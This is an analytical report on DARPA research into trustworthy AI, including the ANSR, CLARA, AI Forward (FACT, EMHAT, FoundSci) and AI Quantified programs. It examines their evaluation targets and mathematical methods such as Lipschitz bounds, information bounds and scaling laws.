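In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two systems combining neural networks with formal reasoning had solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into formal language. A year later, it reported that a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, had solved five of six while working entirely in ordinary language.

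The ANSR papers also contain some evidence for this objection. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the larger models without an automaton followed the rules more often than the smaller ones. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and would probably do better on rules about phrases and length, so a comparison with GPT-4 no longer shows how large Ctrl-G's advantage is.

Even so, a higher success rate is not a guarantee. If a model followed a rule in 99.9% of cases, a user who produced a million texts should expect about a thousand violations, and would not know in advance where they would occur. Ctrl-G would produce none, as long as an automaton could express the rule. Similarly, a computer can check a formal Olympiad proof step by step, whereas human graders had to judge Gemini's solutions. I think the case for hybrids is therefore strongest where engineers can state precisely what they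 want and a single violation would be serious. It is weaker where the main problem is to recognise what is in an image or to work out what a person means.

The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. In the driving study, a logical checker chose the examples that improved a neural network. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) similarly uses Ctrl-G during training to make a language model's attempts follow predefined patterns of reasoning, each expressed as an automaton, so that the model can learn from those attempts.

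Other researchers still give the symbolic part control. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) uses logic programming to direct a drone in a simulated city, and claims advantages over deep learning models. Its running times indicate that the logic is fast enough for decisions in flight, but they do not show that it makes better decisions than those models.

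### CLARA and the objection to attached reasoning tools

DARPA's next program on hybrid systems is based on its objection to "tacking on" reasoning tools. According to the program's web page, *CLARA*, this approach now dominates industry, usually with a large language model at the centre, and typically produces systems with weak assurance.

In the driving study, the model checker can reject a plan that breaks a rule, but it receives only the plan and the list of objects that the model provides, and it cannot correct the list. Ctrl-G has a similar limit. It leaves the language model unchanged and controls which tokens can appear, but the reasoning behind them remains hidden. Some of ANSR's results therefore resemble the approach that CLARA is meant to improve on, although DARPA also asked for deep integration in the ANSR solicitation.

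CLARA calls for learning and reasoning components that fit together at a much finer level, including neural networks, logic programs and Bayesian models, which update probabilities as evidence arrives. In supply planning, for example, a neural network could infer from photographs that a bridge is open. A logic program could then derive that a convoy will arrive by noon because the bridge is open, the road is dry and the trucks have enough fuel. An officer who doubted the conclusion could trace it back to the photographs and check them.

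In CLARA, assurance comes from proofs that software constructs automatically. DARPA wants these proofs to be logically explainable, so that a person can follow them, and computationally tractable, so that a computer can find them in a reasonable time. This approach is narrower than ANSR's mixture of evidence and makes claims easier to check, but a proof about the convoy would depend on the network's assessment of the bridge, just as the drone's proof depended on its street labels.

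DARPA presents CLARA as fundamental research with uses well beyond drones, including logistics, wargaming, medicine, law and "kill webs", which are networks that connect sensors to weapons. It published the call for proposals on 10 February 2026, with a deadline of 17 April. The program has two technical areas and lasts 24 months. Each award can be up to $2 million, less than half of SRI's share of ANSR. It is unclear whether DARPA has made any awards.

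## How did AI Forward choose DARPA's AI research priorities?

DARPA used AI Forward to ask outside researchers which problems in trustworthy AI it should fund, and officials then turned a few of the answers into small projects. Unlike ANSR, AI Forward was not a research program and had no technical areas, performers or numerical targets. Most of the agency's AI work was separate from it. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the Information Innovation Office, said in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that roughly 70% of current programs already involved AI in some way.

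### The three thrusts

Before the workshops, Fisher's deputy, Matt Turek, said in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* that DARPA had conceived the initiative before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He found systems like ChatGPT impressive but not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions, and he wanted AI Forward to identify research that commercial investment might not drive.

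DARPA had already chosen three broad areas, or "thrusts". Foundational theory covers what AI can do in principle, the limits of a particular system and the guardrails it needs. AI engineering is about building systems predictably, so that they work in the field as well as in the laboratory. Human-AI teaming is about making systems that people of varied backgrounds can understand and work with.

Turek compared AI development with bridge building. Bridge engineers know the load and the span, break the problem into smaller ones, and consult standards to find out which beams will work. AI developers, he said, work more like someone who builds a bridge, drives trucks over it, and rebuilds it differently each time it falls down. He wanted a theory that would let developers assemble an AI system from parts and know how the whole would behave.

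### From 800 ideas to 35

DARPA planned one workshop online for June 2023 and another in Boston from late July. About 100 people from companies, universities and government took part in each. KnowInnovation, the firm that ran the sessions, had said it could not manage more than 100 people at a time. Applicants described their background and the ideas they considered most important, and a panel of government AI experts then looked for a varied group of people who could produce new ideas. DARPA turned away anyone who only wanted to listen because it feared that spectators would make the others less engaged.

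Participants began with prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if", wrote their answers on sticky notes and grouped similar ones on a wall. Small groups picked some ideas and discussed what might make each one possible or impossible, while people assigned by DARPA probed for weaknesses. The groups went deeper into the ideas that enough people wanted to pursue. Fisher said the participants started with "probably 800 or so crazy ideas", many of them overlapping, and ended with 35. The participants wrote these up as three-page white papers and recorded ten-minute videos about them.

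This procedure favours ideas that excite the researchers taking part. Fisher described no step that compared the ideas by military value or cost, and she did not explain how officials chose among the final 35. Some participants could also bid for the resulting contracts, so they had a stake in which ideas were chosen. AI Forge, the joint program of 2026, will have a standing forum of universities, companies and government that will also fund and manage projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF).

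Fisher named three technical themes as the most popular:

- human-AI alignment, including systems that are aware of people's intentions and ways for AI to describe intent formally
- the description of social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity
- the detection of attempts to turn people's values into a weapon, and defences against them

Another popular theme was how to anticipate, detect and limit attacks that use AI.

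The formal description of intent matters most for assurance. An officer who orders a drone to "watch the bridge" may want a count of vehicles, a warning if anyone lays explosives, or both. A formal description would state which outcomes count as success, providing the specification needed for a proof.

### The terms of an AI Exploration award

DARPA funded the follow-up work as AI Exploration projects, launching three instead of the planned two. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* and *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* each state that workshops held as part of AI Forward "informed" the project.

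"Informed" could mean that a project began as a workshop idea or only that officials had the white papers available. The connection is clearest for FACT, the project on friction in dialogue, because Fisher listed the same idea among the workshops' results. She also mentioned speeding up science, FoundSci's aim. She gave no example like EMHAT's simulated teammates, although the project fits the thrust on human-AI teaming.

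The awards are small. HigherGov's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024) describes a nine-month feasibility study worth up to $600,000, followed by an optional nine-month proof of concept worth up to $400,000. According to Sweetspot's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, the $1 million total includes any share of the cost that the performer pays. SRI alone received more than five times as much under ANSR. A team can build a prototype and run a few experiments on that budget, but probably not a large trial with soldiers. DARPA uses agreements outside the standard procurement rules, which helps it start work quickly.

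### FACT: useful friction in dialogue

FACT (Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions) responds to DARPA's concern that companies have an incentive to make AI pleasant to use, and that smooth conversation may lead people to accept the AI's output uncritically. Nikhil Krishnaswamy of Colorado State University, whose team won a FACT award in February 2024, wrote in *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (2024) that language models also tend to accept whatever premises they are given, even false ones, and answer accordingly.

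"Friction" here means anything that slows a conversation so that people think again. A system might ask "Have you explored other options?" or list its assumptions and ask whether they are valid. DARPA wanted algorithms that would infer both sides' assumptions and intentions from the conversation, estimate the consequences of possible actions, and decide when to interrupt.

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, tested three types of friction on two kinds of task. In the first, an assistant helped a user make bookings, such as for hotels and restaurants. In the second, an agent had to find and move objects in a simulated household described in text. Another language model, which knew the goal, played the user. The researchers ran each test three times and report the average success rates.

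| Friction added | Bookings | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stating assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

More friction helped with bookings, where restating the user's requirements before confirming them was the best single method. In the household, questions helped, but using all three types together made the agent worse than one that never spoke. İnan and colleagues suspect the agent ran out of steps, since it had a fixed number and used more of them to talk.

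In the household test, the agent without friction could not communicate with the user at all, so some of the gain from questions may come from the information in the answers rather than from slowing down. A test with a simulated user also can't show whether friction achieves FACT's purpose of making people less credulous.

İnan and colleagues also asked ten engineering students to mark friction in existing dialogues. The best agreement between any two students was about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained people often disagree about what counts as friction, it will be hard to specify when a system should supply it.

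The Colorado State team trained a model to intervene when members of a group hold contradictory beliefs. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, used transcripts of groups of five solving a logic puzzle with cards and groups of three working out the weights of coloured blocks. People rarely challenge each other in such conversations. The card groups averaged only about 3.5 suitable challenges each, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more interventions and score them.

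They then trained Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse interventions. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

ΔR is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better intervention than of the worse one when the model is given a written description of the disagreement. ΔR′ is the same quantity without the description, and β is a constant. The loss is zero when β(ΔR + ΔR′) equals 1, so training pushes the model to prefer the better intervention by a set margin. Including both terms makes the model use the description without relying on it entirely.

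GPT-4o also served as the judge, comparing each trained model's interventions with those of a simpler version of the same model. On the card task, it preferred the new method's interventions 75.7% of the time and those of Direct Preference Optimization, a standard way of training on such pairs, 70.8% of the time. The figures were 91.5% and 82.9% on simulated conversations about the blocks, and 90.9% and 89.0% on transcripts of real people discussing them. The gap on the real transcripts was smaller than the margins of error.

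Because GPT-4o had also scored the training examples, these rates partly reflect how well each method learned GPT-4o's preferences. Nath and colleagues checked a sample of 100 pairs with human annotators, who broadly agreed with GPT-4o's choices. The researchers left testing the model in a live group to future work, and warned that too much friction, or friction about the wrong thing, could derail a task.

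The best evidence about people comes from a FACT team led from the University of Southern California. The team's papers, listed by its partner the University of Maryland, include *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), in which Si, Goyal and colleagues had people check factual claims. People worked much faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, and were about as accurate overall. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people without that help. Showing people arguments for and against the claim, a form of friction, made them less likely to over-rely on the model but worked no better than showing them the evidence it had retrieved. The paper appeared within months of the first FACT awards, so the experiments probably began before the funding. The results still support an objection that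 the simulations could not, that a link to good evidence may do as much as a carefully timed question.

The team also used Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) adapted Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, to advise human players on moves and messages. In about a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. The sample was small, and the experiment tested whether the advice helped more than whether players trusted it too much.

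### EMHAT: simulated human teammates

EMHAT (Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams) is meant to help researchers evaluate teams that include an AI system. Researchers have studied human teams for more than a century, but they have few methods for evaluating these mixed teams, and experiments with people are slow and expensive. DARPA therefore proposed "digital twins", programs based on generative AI that imitate human teammates with different personalities and abilities. A lab can put these twins in a team with an AI agent and run the same mission hundreds of times. DARPA chose to measure success by how often the team completes its task compared with a baseline and how well the AI adapts to what the simulated people do.

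FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) describes about 700 such simulations, which completed the first phase of the lab's EMHAT work. In each one, a team of two digital twins and one AI agent had to find victims and carry them to safety. The lab concluded that the AI's reliability and the twins' inclination to trust it were critical to success, but it gave no effect sizes and no comparison with human teams. The setup may also have produced part of the result, because a language model told to play a trusting teammate will probably cooperate more readily with the AI, whether or not trusting people would.

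Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine this weakness in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, a paper from the company Aptima. To find out what a realistic twin would have to reproduce, they searched messages from teams in ASIST, an earlier DARPA program on AI teammates, for patterns that predicted how much people trusted the AI's recommendations and explanations. Some empathetic replies were associated with more trust, but others, such as suggestions, appeared to reduce both trust and coordination, a difference that a simply friendly twin would miss. They also point out that language models may answer trust questionnaires differently from people, and that many twins represent time only as a sequence of events, although human trust grows and fades over time.

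EMHAT's simulations are therefore useful for finding situations worth testing with people. An assurance case would also need evidence that the twins behave like soldiers before it could support a claim about how soldiers will behave.

### FoundSci: models for scientific discovery

Through FoundSci (Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery), DARPA explored whether an AI system could propose new scientific hypotheses worth testing. According to DARPA, existing systems could not, partly because experts had to manually build in each field's assumptions, such as the electrochemical properties of valid proteins. DARPA wanted an "autonomous scientist" that would discover such assumptions itself, track its uncertainty, and use that uncertainty to choose the next experiment.

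Alvaro Velasquez, who also managed ANSR, ran the project. He said in Washington Technology's *Inside DARPA's search for an 'autonomous scientist' to support its researchers* (2023) that he wanted to repeat the success of tools that write computer code, and that the system would assist human scientists rather than replace them. The solicitation used protein folding as an example and called for at least a tenfold improvement in both speed and the size of problem the system could handle.

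DARPA lists FoundSci as complete but gives no results. It is unclear which teams took part, whether any of them met the tenfold target, and whether any hypothesis led to a discovery.

### Which ideas received money

Two of the three projects were in human-AI teaming. None were in foundational theory or AI engineering, although DARPA had described all three thrusts as essential to trustworthy AI. The third project, FoundSci, doesn't fit any thrust well, since its main purpose is to speed up science.

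FACT covers part of human-AI alignment, one of the popular themes, because its algorithms are designed to infer what the user intends. It did not produce a formal description of intent. Nath and colleagues noted that a logic of belief could represent the disagreements their model is meant to detect, but they described those disagreements in ordinary language. This made it easy to train a language model, but a verification program cannot check a plan against ordinary language. FoundSci addressed creativity. None of the three projects addressed social norms, the use of values as a weapon or AI-enabled attacks.

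DARPA may have funded work on these themes elsewhere, since Fisher said the workshop materials were available to all its program managers. She expected them to draw on the materials for new programs, but did not name any.

### The connection with AIQ

AIQ is the obvious candidate for such a program because it is meant to find the kind of theory that Turek found missing, and Fisher listed better evaluation of AI systems among the workshop ideas. DARPA published the AIQ solicitation eight months after her interview.

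The workshops could have influenced AIQ, which came after them, but its aim was older. Before the workshops, Turek already hoped for "foundational techniques" to assess the emergent capabilities of large models, and for measurements that would be valid for AI as well as for people. His comparison with bridges also reappeared in DARPA's announcement of AIQ. He and Fisher led the office that ran both efforts, so the similarity may reflect what its leaders already wanted. DARPA's statements that workshops informed FACT, EMHAT and FoundSci are direct evidence of influence, but the evidence for AIQ shows only that it shared an aim with the workshops.

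## What does AI Quantified promise to guarantee, and how is success measured?

In the AIQ solicitation, DARPA hypothesizes that mathematical methods, combined with advances in measurement and modelling, "will allow guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". Quantifying a capability means putting a number on it, such as the share of questions of a certain kind that a model answers correctly.

This kind of guarantee is about how accurately a method predicts a model's performance, and that performance can be poor. If a method accurately predicted that a model would translate 40% of radio messages correctly, the method would have succeeded even though nobody would want to rely on the model. DARPA sometimes promises more. It also writes of "guaranteed performance", and in DARPA's launch announcement, AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, spoke of ensuring that systems will have the properties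 needed to solve various problems. The solicitation's measures of success fit the narrower promise of accurate prediction. Such predictions would still be useful, since an officer who knew the model was right 40% of the time could avoid using it for work that needs 95%.

The hypothesis could also turn out to be false. DARPA assesses the theory teams on how precisely they establish "the possibility and/or limits of generalization", so a team could succeed by proving that certain test results cannot predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. The armed forces would then know not to rely on those tests.

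### Two failings of current tests

DARPA's first complaint is that all-or-nothing scoring makes some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow, and it cites 2023 research by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. In the earlier example of five-digit numbers, a tester who recorded accuracy per digit could have forecast the jump in fully correct answers from 3% to 59%.

DARPA calls such scoring "improper", which is too strong for some uses. An artillery crew needs every digit of a map reference to be right, so for them the jump from 3% to 59% is real and matters more than accuracy per digit. Strict scoring is better for deciding whether to use the model, though accuracy per digit is better for forecasting.

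The second complaint is that models can reveal their training data. DARPA cites 2023 research by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who found that simple prompts can extract up to thousands of characters of it at a time. According to DARPA, the evidence suggests that the problem gets worse as models become larger and more capable. If an intelligence agency trained a model on its own reports, anyone able to prompt the model could extract passages from them. An ordinary question-and-answer test would not expose this weakness, because a model can answer every question correctly and still repeat a secret report when given the right prompt.

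Better scoring would help with abilities that appear suddenly, but not with leaks. To rule out leaks, evaluators would need to know how a model responds to prompts nobody has tried.

### Three levels of capability

DARPA divides the problem of predicting what a model can do into three levels. At the level of specific problems, researchers study how individual inputs map to outputs, according to IC News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day*. For example, they might test whether a model that correctly works out how long a convoy moving at 40 km/h takes to travel 100 km is still right after someone rewords the question. DARPA describes this as generalizing to the "neighborhood around a point", where the point is the tested question and its neighbours are the reworded versions. A good method would tell evaluators how much they can change the tested question before the answer becomes unreliable.

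At the level of classes of problems, researchers study collections of inputs and outputs. They might ask how often a model will be right about convoys in general, including problems that involve fuel or are written in French. DARPA plans to sort these classes by language ability, type of problem and domain. A method then has to support claims about a whole class, including many problems nobody has tested. Researchers also have to work out how classes combine. An evaluator who knows only that a model reads French well and calculates travel times well can't tell how it will do on a problem that requires both.

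At the level of natural classes, researchers start from a class of problems and ask which model suits it. DARPA calls this the "inverse problem" and gives the example of whether Llama, Meta's family of open models, or Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, would perform better on logical reasoning. It wants to learn which features of a model's architecture, the design of its network, make it good at a given class of problems. Some of the methods it suggests analyse a model before training, which could save developers the cost of training an unsuitable one.

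Success at this last level is easy to achieve by luck. Someone who chose between two models by coin toss would be right half the time, and would make five correct choices in a row about once in 32 attempts. Evaluators can also compare two models without a theory, simply by giving both a few hundred questions and comparing the scores. A theory is more useful when they cannot do this, for instance because nobody has trained the model yet or because real examples of the problem are rare.

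### Theory teams and evaluation teams

DARPA wanted mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians to lead the theory teams (TA1), which derive results about generalization and write software that turns those results into predictions. It wanted computational, cognitive and behavioural scientists who know how to test AI to do the evaluation work (TA2). They run the theory teams' software on large sets of problems and compare it with the best existing methods. A government team helps the evaluators develop the tests.

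Theory teams and evaluators have to agree on what a prediction assumes. DARPA asked each theory team to state the key assumptions behind its predicted accuracy and any special requirements, such as how evaluators should sample the questions. Stating assumptions beforehand prevents a team from inventing one later to excuse a wrong prediction. Kitware, which leads the evaluation, is building software called MAGNET to organise this exchange between teams and evaluators. In MAGNET, an evaluation card will record each claim with its constraints, and Kitware describes the card as a "contract" between developers and evaluators.

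*MAGNET*, a paper about the early prototype, describes the test as checking whether the theoretical guarantees hold in practice, given their assumptions. If a theorem's proof is correct, a wrong prediction means that either the real model does not satisfy one of the theorem's assumptions or the team misapplied the theorem. Finding out which assumption failed could be as useful as a correct prediction, because evaluators would then know when not to trust the method.

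In the first 18-month phase, the teams work on specific problems and classes of problems. In the second, they move on to combinations of classes and to architectures. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 15 January 2025, but the contracts came later. Kitware received its $3,715,656 contract on 19 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a republished federal award notice. SRI, which also works on ANSR, received a $1,768,725 contract on 15 May 2025, according to another SAM Daily notice. It is unclear which technical area SRI's AIQ contract covers. If the whole program began in May 2025, the first phase will end around November 2026 and the second around May 2028.

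DARPA amended the solicitation several times, but the changes seem to have been administrative. The first amendment, issued the day the solicitation was published, added criteria for judging the two-page abstracts that bidders had to submit before a full proposal. DARPA later moved the deadline for full proposals from 13 to 20 August 2024, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary of the fourth amendment, gives the same deadline and lists the original three levels, two technical areas and two phases.

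DARPA also plans to work with the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for measurement standards. The partnership's stated purpose is to let people predict with confidence how AI systems will perform in high-stakes situations. DARPA doesn't describe NIST's role in more detail, so it is unclear whether NIST staff belong to the government evaluation team or will mainly use its results. NIST's usual work suggests a role after the research, turning successful methods into standard tests that buyers can require.

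The armed forces would also have to apply the methods to their own systems. DARPA expects AIQ's work to be unclassified and strongly encourages teams to publish their software as open source, so the program itself is unlikely to evaluate a classified military model.

### Open models tested as closed ones

Companies often sell access to an AI model without releasing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so outside evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the calculations in between. AIQ's goal is to assess capabilities "without access to internals", according to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), DARPA's notice on the government's contracting website. DARPA expects open models to speed up the work because their architecture resembles that of proprietary ones.

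For the tests, DARPA named Llama and asked for at least one of five other models to show that a method works more generally.

| Model | What it does |
|---|---|
| Llama | Writes text |
| Phi-2 | Writes text, with a much smaller network than most |
| ViT | Recognises what is in an image |
| LLaVA | Answers questions about images |
| Kosmos-2 | Describes images and locates objects in them |
| Stable Diffusion | Generates images from a written description |

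The six models cover a wide range, but a team could meet the requirement with only Llama and Phi-2, which both write text, and would then have no evidence about images. ViT is not a generative model, although AIQ is a program about generative AI. All six were available before DARPA published the solicitation, and much more capable models have appeared since. The evaluators can use models outside this list, and Kitware plans to test predictions on "current, full-scale AI models".

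DARPA also wrote that the evaluation will "close" open models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on additional data and so changing their parameters. DARPA does not spell out the procedure, but the most natural reading is that evaluators would fine-tune Llama privately and let the theory teams see only the new model's answers. The published parameters would then no longer match the model under test, and published scores for the original would not reveal the new model's results.

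One advantage of this arrangement over testing a commercial model is that the evaluators hold the parameters and can investigate why a prediction failed. But a fine-tuned Llama is easier to predict, because it keeps the published architecture and probably much of the original's behaviour. An outsider testing a commercial model may not know its architecture or when the company last changed it. A method that works on a "closed" Llama would therefore need a separate test on real proprietary models.

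### How much a 5% error allows

For specific problems, DARPA wants a method to use some of a model's test results to predict others, and the predictions should fall "within 5% of the test value". DARPA suggests leave-*k*-out cross-validation, in which evaluators set aside *k* questions, give the method the results on the rest, and compare its prediction with the model's actual score on the questions set aside. They then repeat this with a different set.

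Suppose a model answers 74% of 800 questions correctly, and a method has to predict its score on 200 more that evaluators drew at random from the same pool. The obvious prediction is 74%, and it requires no theory. It will still miss sometimes, because one sample may happen to contain more hard questions than the other. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the gap between the two scores, is

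√(0.74 × 0.26 × (1/800 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

If DARPA's 5% means percentage points, the prediction is good enough if the result is between 69% and 79%. Chance alone produces a gap larger than 5 points, or 1.44 standard deviations, about 15% of the time. If the 5% is a share of the score, the margin is only 3.7 points, and chance produces a larger gap about 29% of the time. DARPA's wording fits the second reading slightly better, but people often use "5%" to mean five points.

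| Questions with known results | Questions to predict | Missed by more than 5 points | Missed by more than 5% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 15% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 11% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% |

The middle row describes a perfect theory, which would predict the model's true success rate on the entire pool exactly. It would still miss the target 11% of the time if the margin is five points, or 23% if the margin is 5% of the score, because 200 questions are too few to measure that rate precisely. For it to meet the target 95% of the time, evaluators would need to set aside about 300 questions for the first margin or about 540 for the second.

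Success also depends on whether the target applies to every prediction or to the average error. Suppose evaluators split 1,000 questions into five groups of 200 and predict the score on each group from the other four, with a margin of five points. A method that repeated the score from the other four groups would miss the target on at least one group about half the time. If the target applied to the average error, the same method would usually pass, because chance produces an average gap of only about 2.8 points.

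With 8,000 known results and 2,000 questions to predict, the noise is small. Predicting that the new score will equal the known one misses by more than five percentage points about once in 200,000 attempts, and by more than 5% of the score about once in 1,350. This method uses no theory and would meet the target almost every time, so success on a large set of similar questions is hardly evidence for a theory.

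### Predicting questions of a different kind

The target is harder to meet when the new questions differ from the known ones. Suppose the 8,000 known questions each require one calculation, and the 2,000 new questions each require two of equal difficulty. A method that repeated the known score would again predict 74%. If the model had to get both calculations right, and errors in the two were independent, the true rate would be 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%. The prediction would be 19 points too high, and a larger sample would not correct it.

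The 55% figure isn't certain either. If the model always failed both calculations together, it would answer 74% of questions correctly, and if it never failed both, only 48%. Without knowing how the errors are related, an evaluator can say only that the score will be between 48% and 74%, or lower if combining the two steps caused new mistakes. To meet the target reliably, a theory would have to explain how the model combines the steps well enough to narrow this 26-point range to about 10 points or less.

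DARPA's broader aim covers such cases, since it wants teams to take an evaluation result and "accurately predict performance on non-evaluated scenarios". Kitware plans to generate difficult problems from outside the original domain, which would be a much harder test than questions held out from an existing benchmark. The significance of the 5% figure will depend on how many of the evaluators' questions are of this kind.

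### What the target leaves out

A method can predict the average score accurately and still be far off on the number of failures. If it predicts 99% accuracy and the result is 95%, it meets the target on either reading of the target, but the model makes five times as many mistakes as predicted. The drone in the ANSR example needs ten correct street labels in a row, so its chance of success would be 60% instead of the predicted 90%. A target for the error rate would suit safety-critical uses better than a target for accuracy.

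The same problem affects leaks. Suppose a model reveals secret training data in response to one prompt in 10,000. A method that predicted no leaks would be off by only 0.01 percentage points, well within a target of 5 percentage points. If the 5% is instead a share of the measured value, the method would fail, as it should. But to measure the leak rate that precisely with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to try about 15 million randomly chosen prompts. Even then, the result would not cover attackers, who do not choose prompts at random. The 5% target therefore does little to address the second of the two failings that DARPA cited as reasons for the program.

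It does more to address the first, because it rewards measures that change predictably. If a theory team could use per-digit accuracy in small models to predict how often a larger model would get the whole number right, the sudden jump would no longer be a surprise.

The target tests one of the three kinds of guarantee, a checked prediction like the calculation for the bridge deck. It can also support a probabilistic bound. If evaluators drew 60 large sets of questions at random from a collection and a method met the target on every one, the rule of thumb for the fuses would imply, with 95% confidence, that the method misses the target on fewer than about 5% of such sets.

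Theory teams may prove theorems about models, but the target does not test those proofs. Although one result outside the promised range could show that a theorem does not apply to a particular model, no number of correct predictions can establish that a claim holds for every input in a stated set. To establish that, evaluators would have to check the proof and confirm that the real model satisfies its assumptions.

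## Which mathematical methods does AI Quantified use, and what have they achieved?

DARPA lets AIQ's theory teams choose their mathematical methods. In the solicitation, DARPA gives example methods for each of the program's three capability levels, but a team can propose any other method it can defend on mathematical and practical grounds. The examples are a useful guide to the program because DARPA doesn't name the theory teams on its program page.

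All these methods assume some restriction on how a model can behave, then use it to draw conclusions about questions the model hasn't been tested on. The conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption, and large models often violate it, or nobody can check whether they do.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change when its input changes. A function *f* has the Lipschitz constant *L* if, for every two inputs *x* and *y*,

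|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

For example, on a road with a gradient of at most 10%, a driver who has travelled 200 metres horizontally can be at most 20 metres higher or lower than at the start.

For example, a tiny network might decide whether a shape is a truck from one number, its brightness *x*. The first layer computes two signals, 3*x* and *x*. The second layer subtracts *x* from 3*x* and then subtracts 1, so the output is 2*x* − 1, and a positive output means "truck". At a brightness of 0.9, the output is 0.8. The output changes by 2 for each unit of brightness, so *L* is 2, and the label cannot change unless the brightness changes by at least 0.8/2 = 0.4. The proof covers a stated set, every brightness between 0.5 and 1.3.

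Nobody can read *L* directly off a network with billions of parameters. The usual shortcut is to find a bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. In the example, the first layer turns a change of 1 into changes of 3 and 1, with a combined length of √10, or 3.16. The second layer can stretch a change by at most √2, or 1.41. The product is 4.47, so the shortcut guarantees the label only for brightness changes below 0.18, less than half the true distance. The shortcut is too cautious because it assumes that the first layer's output always changes in the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive.

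This overestimate compounds with depth. If engineers stacked 16 such two-layer blocks, the shortcut would overestimate *L* by a factor of 390,625, and the guaranteed distance would shrink to almost nothing. Transformers, the type of network behind Llama and most other language models, also rely on attention, a step in which each token takes in information from others. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless engineers limit the size of its inputs.

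Measuring distance is also a problem for language. "The bridge is open to trucks" and "The bridge is not open to trucks" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Evaluators can use a Lipschitz bound to determine which rewordings are safe only if their measure of distance reflects meaning.

Even with a good measure of distance, evaluators can need an impractical number of tests. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each question, and the distance between two questions is the largest difference in any of the ten. Suppose also that the model's chance of success never differs between two questions by more than the distance between them. To know that chance within five percentage points everywhere, evaluators need a tested question within 0.05 of every possible one. A grid of ten values for each number would achieve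 this, but it contains ten billion questions. If only two numbers described each question, a hundred questions would be enough. The method is therefore most promising where the questions in a class differ in only a few ways that matter.

The solicitation contains no published result on this approach to language models. DARPA's source for the approach is a 2023 personal communication from Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University.

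### Information bounds

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. According to DARPA, proofs about the mutual information between a model's input and output can establish what the model can and cannot do.

Inability is easier to prove. If a question has *M* equally likely answers, and the input contains *I* bits of information about which one is right, Fano's inequality gives

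error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose a model must identify which of 1,024 map squares contains a vehicle. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10. If a blurred photograph provides only 4 bits of information about the position, the model will be wrong at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%, of the time. This limit holds for every model, however large, so it could show the armed forces when they need a better camera rather than a better model.

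A high value of *I* does not prove ability, because the information may be in a form that no practical program can use. For example, a message encrypted with a public key, together with that key, determines the original text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text without the private key.

Theorists can prove ability by limiting how much a model has memorised. Under a standard theorem, the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its *n* training examples and its accuracy on new ones is at most √(I/2n), where *I* is the information its parameters contain about the training examples, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The theorem guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points only if the parameters contain no more than one nat for every 200 examples. Nobody can measure this information reliably for a model with billions of parameters, and the leaks that DARPA cites show that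 models store some passages word for word. The theorem also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

### Scaling laws

Developers train language models to reduce their loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is an equation fitted to the losses of many models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

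loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model with unlimited data. The equation gives these losses for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and for one with ten times as much of both:

| Part of the loss | Original size | Ten times larger |
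|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Due to limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A developer can therefore fit the equation to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before training it. Of the methods here, this is the closest to the checked prediction for the bridge deck.

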